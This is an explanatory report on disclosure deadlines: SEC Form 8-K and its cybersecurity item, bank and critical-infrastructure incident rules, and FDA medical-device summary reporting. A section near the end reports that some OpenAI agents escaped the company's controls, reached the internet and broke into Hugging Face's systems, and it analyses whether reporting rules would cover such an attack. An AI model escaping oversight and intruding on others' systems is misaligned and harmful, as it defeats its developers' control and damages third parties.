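In June 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron, the SEC proposed to raise the number of items to 22 and cut the deadline to two business days, with a two-business-day extension available on request. In July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which told companies to disclose material changes in their finances or operations "on a rapid and current basis" and left the details to the SEC. The SEC's final rule, *Additional Form 8-K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date* (Release 33-8400, 2004), took effect on 23 August 2004.

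The rule added eight items to Form 8-K. For seven of them, the SEC gave companies protection if they file late. The eighth covers a stock exchange's notice that a company no longer meets its listing rules. The SEC also moved two items, private sales of shares and changes to shareholders' rights, from periodic reports to Form 8-K, and widened two existing items.

One of the widened items covers director departures. Before 2004, a company had to report a director's resignation only if the director had left over a disagreement, had written a letter describing it, and had asked the company to publish it. The director therefore controlled the trigger and could keep the matter private. Now the company must report any director's departure, and must describe the disagreement if an executive officer knows of one.

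About 85 investors, companies, accountants and lawyers wrote to the SEC about the proposal. Many feared that the form would make companies disclose news too early. They said that disclosing a non-binding letter of intent would feed speculation and help competitors, and several companies added that few of their letters of intent ever led to a deal. The SEC limited the item to enforceable agreements. Other commenters warned that a customer could seek better terms by threatening to end a contract, which would force a damaging disclosure. In response, the SEC made clear that negotiations alone do not trigger a filing.

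The SEC also wanted companies to explain why a senior executive had left. It dropped the idea after commenters warned that disclosing an illness could be embarrassing and that executives might sue for defamation. As a result, a company can report its chief executive's departure under a bright-line item without giving the reason.

One of the items that the SEC dropped altogether covered the loss of business from a major customer. The SEC agreed with commenters that a customer often cuts its orders gradually, so no single day marks the loss. The company in the example above has to report only because its customer sent a notice.

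Comment letters on the deadline ranged from support for two business days to requests for ten. The SEC chose four for all the mandatory items, with no extension. It had reviewed about 68,000 earlier filings and found that 74% had arrived within four business days of the event, although it had not checked whether companies had given the right event date. The SEC expected each company to file five more reports a year, up from its first estimate of two more. That made 59,000 additional reports across all companies, at a cost of about $44 million.

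Bernstein (2004), a law journal article that Lerman and Livnat summarise in the study described next, argued that companies would need time to analyse complex transactions, that hurried reports would be worse, and that a large increase in filings would make each one less informative.

### How promptly companies file

Lerman and Livnat (2008), in *The New Form 8-K Disclosures*, tested these predictions on 127,273 reports that 5,457 companies filed in 2005 and 2006. For each report, they compared trading in the three days around the filing date with trading over roughly two months before the event. Average volume was 56% higher than usual, and the typical squared price movement was about two and a half times its usual size. The reaction was slightly stronger around the event itself. Both measures rose for every item on the form, new and old, which is evidence against the idea that investors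 had stopped reading.

The market reacted more strongly to quarterly and annual reports after 2004, even with the new filings. Lerman and Livnat suggest that investors use these reports to work out how events they already knew about affected the company. Shares have also tended to earn unusually high returns around earnings announcements. *The Disappearing Earnings Announcement Premium* finds that this premium was much smaller after 2004, by 36 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on average, and names the new Form 8-K rules as a possible cause. The two findings can both be true because the first concerns the size of the reaction in either direction and the second concerns the average gain.

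Nearly 95% of the reports in the 2005–2006 sample arrived within four business days. Carter and Soo (1999), reviewed by Lerman and Livnat, found that companies filed about a quarter of 5,736 reports from 1993 late, under older and longer deadlines. So companies became more punctual as the deadline got shorter. The improvement can't all be attributed to the new rule, because companies had also moved to electronic filing and, after Sarbanes-Oxley, their executives had to certify that important news reached them.

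The 95% figure covers only filed reports, so it leaves out any event that a company judged immaterial and never reported. The companies also supplied the event dates used to measure the delays.

Companies seem to use the four days they have. About a third of the on-time reports on mandatory items came on the last permitted day, compared with the fifth that would if companies spread their filings evenly over the day of the event and the four days after it. Some of this bunching must be due to the time it takes to draft a report and have lawyers read it. The Reynolds Center's guide for journalists, *Business Beats Basics* (2024), nevertheless warns readers to watch for companies that miss the deadline or file at the last minute.

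Carter and Soo found that companies filed bad news later than good news and missed the deadline for it more often. Lerman and Livnat found a similar difference under the new rules, and a bigger reaction to good news on the day of the event. They think this is probably because managers announce good news immediately in a press release and leave bad news for the form.

A company can also influence when an event happens. About a fifth of the reports in the 2005–2006 sample were filed within a day of a quarterly or annual report, and these were slightly more punctual than the rest. Lerman and Livnat conjecture that companies planning to file around then time the event to fall just before the periodic report is due.

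Impairments give companies the most room to delay. A company that concludes in the middle of a quarter that it must write down an asset has four business days to report it. If it reaches the same conclusion while preparing its quarterly or annual accounts, it may include the write-down in that quarterly or annual report instead. The exception makes sense because accountants usually test for impairments when they prepare accounts, and a separate report a few days earlier would add little. But it also gives a company that would rather wait a reason to postpone the test until then. *Are Current Disclosures Current?* (2024), a study of impairment filings, examines this exception and points out that it allows companies to delay.

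### Trading in the gap

For up to four business days, a company's directors and executives may know something that other investors don't. In *The 8-K Trading Gap*, Cohen, Jackson and Mitts (2015) examined insiders' trades during that time. According to Beaumont (2015), in *8-K Gap*, they started with more than 160,000 filings over ten years and identified 15,419 in which insiders had traded between the event and the filing.

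These trades earned an average of 42 basis points more than market movements would explain. When insiders bought shares on the open market, which is less common than exercising options or receiving shares as pay, they earned 163 basis points, or $1,630 on a $100,000 purchase. They were right more often than not about which way the filing would move the price, and Cohen and colleagues put the probability that this was luck at practically zero.

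Insiders might have done as well in any week because they are good at valuing their own company, so Cohen and colleagues ran a test that left out insiders' trades. For reports of new business agreements, which are usually good news, they calculated the return from buying the shares on the day of the agreement and selling just before the company disclosed it. The return averaged 35.4 basis points, so the information was valuable to anyone who held it.

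These numbers could have more innocent explanations. Columbia Law School's *Public Company Insiders Regularly Profit by Trading on Information* stresses that the paper does not consider whether anyone broke the law. Mondaq's *New Study Released on the 8-K Trading Gap* adds that it does not establish the direction of causation. An insider may buy because of the coming news, or a company may take longer over a filing for reasons unrelated to the trade. The profits are also partly notional, because insiders who buy and sell within six months must hand any gain to the company. Most of them therefore could not have profited by selling when the news came out.

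Press releases also complicate the test that leaves out insiders. If a company announces an agreement on the second day and files its Form 8-K on the fourth, the price will probably rise on the second day, and the calculation will count that rise as a gain during the gap even though everyone had the news by then. Lerman and Livnat found that companies often publicise good news early, so this probably happened with some of the agreements. Early press releases would not explain why insiders who bought before them were so often right.

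An SEC mistake provided cleaner evidence that a head start has value. For years, the agency sent filings to some investors before the public could see them. *Trading Against the Random Expiration of Private Information* (Bolandnazar, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that the length of the head start was effectively random, and so unrelated to the company or its news. The investors who had the filings early traded on them, and traded more aggressively when they expected the public release to come soon. These head starts were far shorter than four business days. Still, the result suggests that a shorter deadline may cut the profits from early knowledge proportionally less than it cuts the time, because informed traders hurry.

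A bill in Congress would have given the SEC a year to write rules requiring companies to adopt policies "reasonably designed" to stop insiders from trading during the gap, according to the National Law Review. The House passed it 384 to 7 in January 2020, Mondaq reported, but it did not become law that year. Mondaq's *Bills Introduced to Address 8-K Trading Gap* describes a later attempt.

### Choosing a trigger

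The history of Form 8-K supports listing reportable events wherever the drafters can name them in advance. Anyone can compare the date a chief executive resigned with the date of the filing, and a company has no good excuse for being late. But a list protects investors only against events that somebody has thought of. The SEC did not add an item for material cyberattacks, Item 1.05, until 2023. Before then, a hacked company could choose whether to report the attack under the form's voluntary item.

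A rule based on materiality can cover new kinds of event and gradual changes that no list would catch, but it lets the company decide when a change has become important. The SEC then reduced the consequences of filing late for the judgement-based items. That was fair to managers who have to guess quickly, but it means that the companies with the most room to delay also face the lightest consequences. The quarterly report limits the delay, because the missing news has to appear there.

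Regulators in other fields could also copy some of the ways Form 8-K reduces delay. Item 2.03 limits how long the start of the reporting period can be postponed because a company doesn't know about an event. Under Item 2.05, a company that has decided to close a factory but can't yet estimate the cost must report the decision without waiting for the estimate, then add the estimate within four business days of making it. The form's cover also gives the event date, which is easy to include and made the studies above much easier to do.

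People who know the news before it is reported can always gain something from a four-day delay. In a safety case, the gain may have nothing to do with shares, since a manufacturer that has found a fault can keep selling the product until it has to report the fault. If a proper report takes four days to draft, a regulator can keep the deadline but ban the profitable conduct in the meantime, such as trading the shares or selling the product.

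## Cyberattack notices from listed companies, banks and infrastructure operators

A listed US bank hit by ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, must notify its banking regulator within hours and must tell investors if the attack is material. Once a pending rule takes effect, the bank will also have to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure defend their computers. Each report has its own deadline, and only the one to investors is public.

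### What starts each clock

Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K has required most listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. Companies have no fixed deadline for making that determination, but CFO Dive quotes the SEC's requirement that they do so "without unreasonable delay following discovery". When the SEC adopted the rule, it gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as postponing a board committee's meeting beyond the usual time or extending the company's own deadlines for assessing incidents.

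The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. The company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response. If it doesn't yet have some of the required information, it must say so in the filing and add the information within four business days of learning it.

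The bank rule dates from 2021, and banks have had to comply since May 2022. A bank must notify its main federal regulator (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) as soon as possible and within 36 hours of determining that it has had a "notification incident". This is an incident that has caused actual harm to a computer system or its data and that has materially disrupted the bank's services or a major business line, is reasonably likely to do so, or threatens the country's financial stability. The bank can give notice by phone or email. The rule requires no set form or follow-up report, and the regulators keep the notice confidential.

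The regulators first proposed starting the 36 hours when a bank believed in good faith that such an incident had occurred. After comments from the industry, they changed the start to when the bank determines that one has occurred. The rule also covers companies that provide services to banks. They must tell the affected banks as soon as possible about an incident that disrupts, or is likely to disrupt, those services for four hours or more.

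Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. It requires an operator to report to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom. When CISA proposed the detailed rule in 2024, it said reaching a reasonable belief should take hours, not days. An operator must send updates when it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA the incident is over. Regulators may not use a report by itself to punish the operator, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom-of-information request. CISA must, however, publish anonymous findings from the reports every quarter.

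| Duty | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1.05 | The company determines that the incident is material | Four business days | SEC and investors | Yes |
| Bank rule | The bank determines that a notification incident has occurred | 36 hours | Main federal banking regulator | No |
| Infrastructure Act, attack | The operator reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours | CISA | Only as anonymous findings |
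| Infrastructure Act, ransom | The operator pays | 24 hours | CISA | Only as anonymous findings |

A ransom payment is the only starting moment in the table that an outsider could date without knowing what the firm's staff thought. Of the other three, reasonable belief is the hardest to postpone, because investigators can compare the report with the staff's emails and system logs from the time. A determination of materiality is easier to postpone because it happens only when someone makes it.

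### Which of the duties are in force

The Act's reporting duties are not yet in force because they depend on CISA's final rule. In September 2025, CISA delayed the rule's publication to May 2026, past Congress's October 2025 deadline (Inside Privacy, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*). It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

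The proposed version covered about 316,000 organisations by CISA's estimate. Many commenters asked CISA to narrow the scope and match the rule more closely to other federal rules. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies could not check this in October because the government had not published the text, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

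The bank rule and Item 1.05 are both in force. The bank rule has support from the firms it covers, but the banks want the SEC to repeal Item 1.05.

### One attack, hour by hour

Suppose a listed bank suffers a ransomware attack in April 2027, and CISA's rule has taken effect by then with the deadlines in the Act.

| Hour | Date and time | Event | Deadline it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| −504 | Friday 19 March, 2 a.m. | Attackers enter the bank's network unnoticed | None |
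| 0 | Friday 9 April, 2 a.m. | The ransomware locks the payment servers, and staff notice | None |
| 4 | Friday 9 April, 6 a.m. | Security staff reasonably believe that this is a covered attack | CISA by Monday 12 April, 6 a.m. (hour 76) |
| 8 | Friday 9 April, 10 a.m. | Managers determine that many customers will be unable to make payments all weekend | Banking regulator by Saturday 10 April, 10 p.m. (hour 44) |
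| 60 | Sunday 11 April, 2 p.m. | The bank pays the ransom | CISA by Monday 12 April, 2 p.m. (hour 84) |
| 134 | Wednesday 14 April, 4 p.m. | Executives determine that the attack is material | Form 8-K by Tuesday 20 April, 5:30 p.m. (hour 279.5) |

On Friday afternoon the bank phones its regulator, which can ask whether other banks use the same software. The bank pays the ransom before its 72-hour report is due, so the Act allows it to cover the attack and the payment in one report, which it sends to CISA early on Monday. CISA can then warn other operators without naming the bank.

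The executives take until Wednesday to decide whether the attack is material because they only learn that day that the attackers also copied the records of two million customers. Investors read about the attack on the following Tuesday, 32 days after the break-in. Detection takes 21 of those days, the decision on materiality takes five, and the four business days for filing the notice, plus a weekend, take six.

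If the executives had decided on the first Friday, the filing would have been due on Thursday 15 April. If they had waited until 30 April, it would have been due on 6 May, and the SEC would have had to show that three weeks was unreasonably long. None of the three duties applies to the 21 days before discovery.

The bank could also ask to postpone publication, which Item 1.05 allows if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can grant up to 30 days, then another 30 and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, a final 60. With the full 120 days, the bank's filing would move from 20 April to 18 August.

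### How companies have used Item 1.05

Early filers often used Item 1.05 before they had decided whether an incident was material. In January 2024 Microsoft reported under that item that hackers working for a foreign state had read some senior executives' email. It said the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer. Because Item 1.05 requires a report only when an incident is material, a reader could reasonably have concluded that this one was.

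In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, said that Item 1.05 was for material incidents only. He encouraged companies to report any other incidents under the voluntary Item 8.01. If a company later found that such an incident was material, it would then have four business days to file under Item 1.05. In a second statement, in June, he explained that a company could discuss an attack privately with suppliers and others without breaking Regulation FD.

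Companies used Item 1.05 less after the May statement. *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), signed by Consumer Reports and three other groups, counts 17 companies that filed under Item 1.05 in the rule's first six months and nine that filed under other items. Only nine more companies used Item 1.05 in the rest of the first year. (The letter gives the year's total as 27, but 17 and nine add up to 26.) Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counts 41 companies that reported incidents on Form 8-K from April 2024, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. The law firm also found that recent reports included more detail about the affected systems and data than the first ones had.

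Item 1.05 filings fell by more than half in 2025, according to *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) and four banking groups. They argue that companies are managing without the item. But Gerding had asked companies to report immaterial incidents under Item 8.01 instead, so his guidance should also have reduced Item 1.05 filings. The counts don't measure how many material attacks went unreported.

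At least one company, AT&T, has delayed disclosure under the Attorney General's power to allow it. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers, and it disclosed this on 12 July, after the Justice Department had twice approved a delay. Cooley's *Cybersecurity Form 8-Ks* reports that the SEC's staff later asked whether AT&T had found the incident material at all, since the company said in its Item 1.05 filing that it expected no material effect on its finances. The staff did not question the delay. A breach can be material for other reasons, such as the loss of customers' trust, but the filing did not make clear whether AT&T thought this one was.

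In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV, also known as BlackCat, complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the lending software company MeridianLink, had not reported the attack within four business days. The group was wrong because Item 1.05 did not apply until December, and its four days run from when the company decides the attack is material, not from the attack itself.

### The banks' case against early publication

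In May 2025 the five groups asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* calls the disclosures required under Item 1.05 "often premature". In a 2026 letter, the groups argue that banks already face at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements for cyberattacks. Those reports let agencies assess an attack and warn other firms before the attackers know they have been noticed. A public filing during an attack shortens that time and may draw other criminals to the same weakness.

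SIFMA also objects that a company has to commit itself to statements in the first days, before it has all the facts. A shareholder may sue over a statement that turns out to be wrong, and an insurer may use the filing to deny a claim. The SEC gave Item 1.05 the same protection for late filings that it gave seven other items in 2004, but this does not cover errors in a filed report. The groups also consider the Attorney General's exception too narrow, because a company has to take its request to the FBI or another agency while it is still working out what happened.

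Consumer Reports replies that several famous attacks, including those on SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare, became public long before repairs or investigations were finished, and that both continued anyway. It cites an IBM estimate that companies take 258 days on average to contain a breach, so waiting for containment could keep investors uninformed for most of a year. The banks propose a less drastic change that would let each company publish under Item 8.01 once it has finished its materiality analysis. That item has no deadline, so a slow company would face a firm date only when its next periodic report was due, and half-yearly reporting would push that date back further.

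Investors also lose if insiders trade before the news comes out. Equifax took 40 days in 2017 to announce a breach affecting more than 140 million people. Jun Ying, an executive who had worked out what was happening, sold his shares before the announcement and later went to prison for insider trading.

Consumer Reports argues that attackers trying to extort a company gain no leverage by threatening to tell the SEC, because the company must disclose a material attack anyway and has nothing to report if the attack is immaterial. This holds once the company has decided whether the attack is material. Before then, a complaint from the attackers could make an honest delay look like concealment, so the threat has some force in the days when the company is under most pressure.

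In *SEC Solicitation of Public Comment on Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors asks the SEC to leave its 2023 cybersecurity rules alone, because companies have had too little experience with them to justify a change. The letter covers the SEC's general rules on the content of company filings, and its short section on cybersecurity mostly discusses the yearly description of how a company manages cyber risk, with less attention to Item 1.05.

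The banks' argument for repeal is strongest for banks themselves, because their regulators hear of a serious attack within 36 hours. A listed clothing retailer may have no regulator to tell, and without Item 1.05 the government and investors might not hear of an attack for months. The overlap with confidential reports would justify a longer deadline for firms that have already filed one, which is a much smaller change than repeal. Confidential reports also don't reach shareholders, the people Item 1.05 is meant to inform.

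SEC chairman Paul Atkins has signalled that he doubts the item is useful, and Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025) expected the SEC to revise it or give it less attention. The rule still applied in September 2026, when Merken and Scarcella described it in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). The SEC proposed cutting disclosure that November, but the proposal concerned executive pay.

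### When the attacker is a company's own AI model

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped the company's controls, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as Merken and Scarcella report. If a listed developer's model did the same, Item 1.05 would probably not cover the harm to the other company.

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence "on or conducted through a registrant's information systems" (a registrant is a company that files reports with the SEC). An attack launched from the developer's own computers fits that wording. But the occurrence must also jeopardize "a registrant's information systems or any information residing therein". Read literally, this might include the systems of another listed company. That reading is unlikely to prevail, because the rest of the item concerns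 the effect on the filing company. It also would not cover the systems of an unlisted victim such as Hugging Face.

The developer might still have to file if its agent broke through internal controls on the way out, because that may have endangered the developer's own systems. The SEC has said that an accident can count as an unauthorized occurrence. The definition also includes systems that a company uses but does not own, so an attack on a supplier that stores the developer's data could qualify. Either incident would also have to be material to the developer's investors, perhaps because it led to lawsuits or drove customers away.

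The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident treats a "series of related unauthorized occurrences" as one incident, so a company can't avoid reporting by judging each small action separately. This would help if an AI agent made many minor intrusions over a few weeks. SIFMA wants the SEC to delete the phrase, because the rule does not define "related" or limit how far apart the occurrences can be.

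Few frontier developers have to file reports with the SEC. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have done so for years. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026, but its duty to submit Forms 8-K and 10-Q begins only when the SEC declares its registration statement effective, normally just before the shares go on sale. Until then, Anthropic has to keep its prospectus accurate, which would include disclosing a material attack. A private developer with no registered securities does not have to file these reports, however capable its models are.

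Materiality also depends on the size of the company. An AI incident that cost $100 million would be less than 0.03% of a year's revenue at Alphabet, which takes in more than $350 billion. The same incident, with the same harm to victims, could be material at a smaller company whose only business is AI.

The bank rule and the Infrastructure Act require the organisation whose systems or services are harmed to report the attack. This makes sense when the attacker is a criminal, who is unlikely to report it. When the attacker is an AI agent, the developer running it has the logs and may discover the attack before the victim does. Neither rule requires the developer to tell the victim, and the victim has no reporting deadline until it notices the attack.

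## Medical device reports that were moved from events to summaries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives over two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve medical devices. Since 1997 it has twice let manufacturers replace some of these reports with quarterly summaries. The first attempt ended in 2019, after journalists found that more than a million incidents had gone into a database that doctors could not see.

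### The ordinary duty

A manufacturer must report within 30 calendar days of becoming aware that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same limit applies to a malfunction that would likely cause death or serious injury if it happened again, so the duty covers many near misses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the limit drops to five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports.

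The reporting period starts when the manufacturer has information from any source, such as a surgeon's complaint, that reasonably suggests a reportable event. Manufacturers therefore have less room to delay the start than companies reporting cyberattacks under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which must first determine that an attack is material. But manufacturers often depend on others to tell them about events. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions.

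The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which doctors, engineers and lawyers search for signs of trouble. The agency warns that nobody can use these reports to calculate how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and the database doesn't show how often people use each device.

### Alternative Summary Reporting

By the mid-1990s, about 15 staff were reviewing the thousands of reports that arrived each month. Larry Kessler, then a senior FDA official, later called reading so many similar reports one by one "mind-numbing". In July 1997 he wrote to the makers of 12 types of device, including catheters, breast implants, pacemaker electrodes and mechanical heart valves, and offered them an exemption that let them send a quarterly table instead of individual reports. The memo, *Summary Reporting Approval for Adverse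 Events* (1997), explained that the FDA already knew these events well and could monitor them through summaries.

Manufacturers still had to report individually any event that required a five-day report, any fire or explosion, any single failure that seriously injured several people, and anything they considered unusual. They also had to report deaths individually, except some involving heart valves that had been implanted for at least five years. Makers of high-risk devices could use summaries only after the device had been on the market for two years.

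At first, summaries gave only totals for each device model. From October 1999 the FDA asked for one line per event, with the device, the type of harm, the date the manufacturer became aware, and numerical codes for what went wrong. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2000), the guidance for the programme, also required manufacturers with no eligible events to send a cover sheet saying so, much as US employers with no injuries must still post an injury summary.

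The summaries didn't describe what happened. Without a description, as the FDA later explained, a reader who sees one code for corrosion and another for an electrical fault can't tell which caused the other. For most devices, the summary lines also lacked the date of the event, so nobody could use them to measure the detection delay.

The summaries were slow as well. The FDA assigned each event to the quarter in which its individual report would have been due, and the summary was due a month after the quarter ended. A manufacturer that learned of an event on 1 June therefore had until 31 October, 152 days later, to report it. If the manufacturer didn't yet have all the codes, it could hold the event for another quarter.

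The FDA granted 108 exemptions over the life of the programme, according to Jeff Shuren, then head of its device centre, in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. The agency had published the list of exempt devices at the start, but by 2019 it would not give journalists a complete one. It kept the summaries in an internal database because, it said, their format did not fit MAUDE. Outsiders could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which could take up to two years.

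### The stapler reports

Surgical staplers cut and seal tissue in one movement. If a stapler cuts a major blood vessel without sealing it, the patient can bleed to death within minutes. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler jam during an appendix operation, searched MAUDE for similar cases and found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had either had a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

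*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, published by KFF Health News in March 2019, reported that the FDA's public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while an internal database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon searching MAUDE for that year would have seen less than 1% of the total. Across all devices, at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016. Robert Califf, who ran the FDA from 2016 to 2017, said he had never heard of the internal reporting programme.

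Two months later the FDA gave its advisers a fuller count, reported in KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. The agency had received nearly 110,000 reports of malfunctions or injuries from 2011 to 2018, and more than 56,000 of them had not been public. The hidden share is much smaller than for 2016 alone, partly because this count includes reports about the staples as well as the staplers.

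Reports on staples also show how an exemption can distort a trend. Medtronic, whose subsidiary Covidien makes staplers, publicly reported 1,000 staple malfunctions or injuries in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. Someone looking only at MAUDE could have concluded that the staples had suddenly become far more dangerous.

The exemptions could mislead buyers too. Medtronic had used them for staplers until July 2017, while its main rival, Ethicon, said it had not. A hospital comparing the two companies in MAUDE would have seen a full record for Ethicon but only a partial one for Medtronic. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors printouts of only the public reports.

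Breast implants were a larger case than staplers. Their makers had sent more than 350,000 injury reports through summaries, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The FDA had also granted separate exemptions for injuries alleged in lawsuits. Under one of these, a maker of pelvic mesh could file a single public injury report and attach a nonpublic spreadsheet of as many as 1,175 cases.

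### What the FDA did next

The FDA had begun to change the programme before the investigation. In 2017 it required manufacturers to file a public companion report with the number of events in each summary, and it revoked most of the exemptions. It still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports under the programme in the first nine months of 2018, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

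Staplers lost their eligibility in February 2019. In June the FDA closed the programme, revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and published the old summaries, which came to over six million records. In October 2021 it moved staplers out of its lowest-risk class, which increased its oversight of them.

Manufacturers can still get exemptions from individually reporting events they find in certain patient registries, which medical societies run to track particular devices. The FDA grants these exemptions case by case and requires summary reports in return, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Highlights Exemptions for Real World Data-identified AEs*.

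### Quarterly malfunction summaries

The current programme, Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting, began in August 2018, before the old one closed. It covers more than 5,600 device types, far more than its predecessor, but it accepts summaries only for malfunctions. Manufacturers must report every death and serious injury individually. A manufacturer of an eligible device can start using summaries without asking permission, though device types less than two years old are generally not eligible.

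| | Individual reports | Alternative summaries, 1997–2019 | Malfunction summaries, since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions | Known injuries and malfunctions, some heart-valve deaths | Malfunctions |
| Longest time from awareness to report | 30 days, or 5 working days | 152 days, or longer if codes were missing | 122 days |
| Description of what happened | Yes | No | Yes, one for each group of similar events |
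| Public | Yes | No, apart from a total after 2017 | Yes, with the number of events |

A manufacturer files a separate summary for each combination of brand, model and type of problem. Each summary must describe the malfunctions, state how many there were and explain the results of the manufacturer's investigation. The FDA publishes the summaries in its MAUDE database.

The FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting for Manufacturers* (2024) sets out five situations in which a manufacturer must go back to individual reports:

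- It has filed a five-day report about the same kind of malfunction.
- It is recalling the device over the malfunction, unless the recall is in the lowest-risk class.
- The FDA decides that it needs individual reports to deal with a public health issue.
- The FDA bars the manufacturer from using summaries, for instance because it has broken the reporting rules.
- The malfunction is of a type that the manufacturer has never reported for that device. Only the first such event needs its own report.

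Suppose a manufacturer learns of 40 battery failures in an eligible device during January and February 2027. It has reported this kind of failure before, so its summary is due on 30 April. On 10 March it tells the FDA that it is recalling the device to fix the battery. From then on, it must report each new battery failure individually within 30 days, and it must send the FDA a summary of the 40 earlier failures by 9 April. On 12 May the manufacturer learns that one of the 40 seriously injured a patient. It has until 11 June to report that injury individually, and it must reduce the number in the summary to 39 so that the FDA doesn't count the event twice.

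The new-type rule deals with the most obvious risk of summaries, that a new kind of fault will go unreported for months. But it relies on the manufacturer to classify faults honestly. If a battery starts failing for a different reason, the manufacturer could classify this as the old problem and leave it for the quarterly summary.

### The case for summaries

Device records in MAUDE rose from 868,406 for 2016 to 2,888,001 for 2025, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, even though by 2025 one summary could cover many malfunctions. In a pilot of summary reporting, manufacturers filed over 87% fewer reports while keeping the essential information, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices and Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program for Manufacturers* (2017). The FDA argues that grouping similar events makes trends easier to see and leaves its staff more time for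 deaths, injuries and new problems.

That is a good argument when the faults are routine. The thousandth report of a known battery failure adds almost nothing but one more to the count, which a summary also provides. But summaries arrive later. If a manufacturer learns of malfunctions evenly through the quarter, its summary reaches the FDA on average about 76 days after it learns of them, compared with 30 days at most under the ordinary rule. When members of the public objected to the new programme, the agency conceded that some reports would arrive later but denied that this would harm patients. The FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018) points to the exceptions for urgent problems.

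The staplers are a harder test, because the FDA had the information all along. S. Lori Brown, then an FDA official, found that manufacturers had filed more than 5,100 stapler reports in the first 28 months of summaries, or about 2,200 a year. By 2016 the internal database was receiving more than four times as many a year. Kessler had designed the programme so that reviewers could quickly spot this kind of rise. Surgeons were also using staplers more, which may explain some of the increase. The FDA did not propose stricter regulation until April 2019, after the press coverage and its own review.

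It is hard to say whether individual reports would have led the FDA to act sooner. By March 2018 the agency had also received more than 41,000 individual reports about staplers and staples, including 366 deaths, and had already warned doctors about the risks. It may have lacked attention or willingness to act, which no reporting format can fix. But the hidden summaries kept people outside the agency from seeing how many problems had been reported. Kwazneski published an article in 2013 on "unacknowledged" stapler problems, and he could have made a much stronger case with the FDA's own figures.

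The events in the old programme were well known mainly to the FDA and the manufacturers, although the FDA called them well known without that qualification. A surgeon choosing a stapler needs to know how often it fails, even if the regulator no longer learns anything from each new failure. Publishing the summaries meets most of this need and takes the regulator little effort. The same is true for any regulator that receives periodic summaries, including the quarterly ones that some AI developers must now submit.

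Although the summaries are public, counting MAUDE entries gives the wrong number of malfunctions, because one entry may cover a single malfunction or several hundred. The FDA now requires manufacturers to put the number of events in a dedicated field, which at least lets software add them up.

### Late and undated reports

The comparison so far assumes that individual reports arrive within 30 days, but many don't. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022 and found that 13.6% were late, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. Most of the late reports arrived after more than 180 days. Reports that late made up 9.1% of all reports, or about 400,000, according to HealthDay's *Considerable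 Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025).

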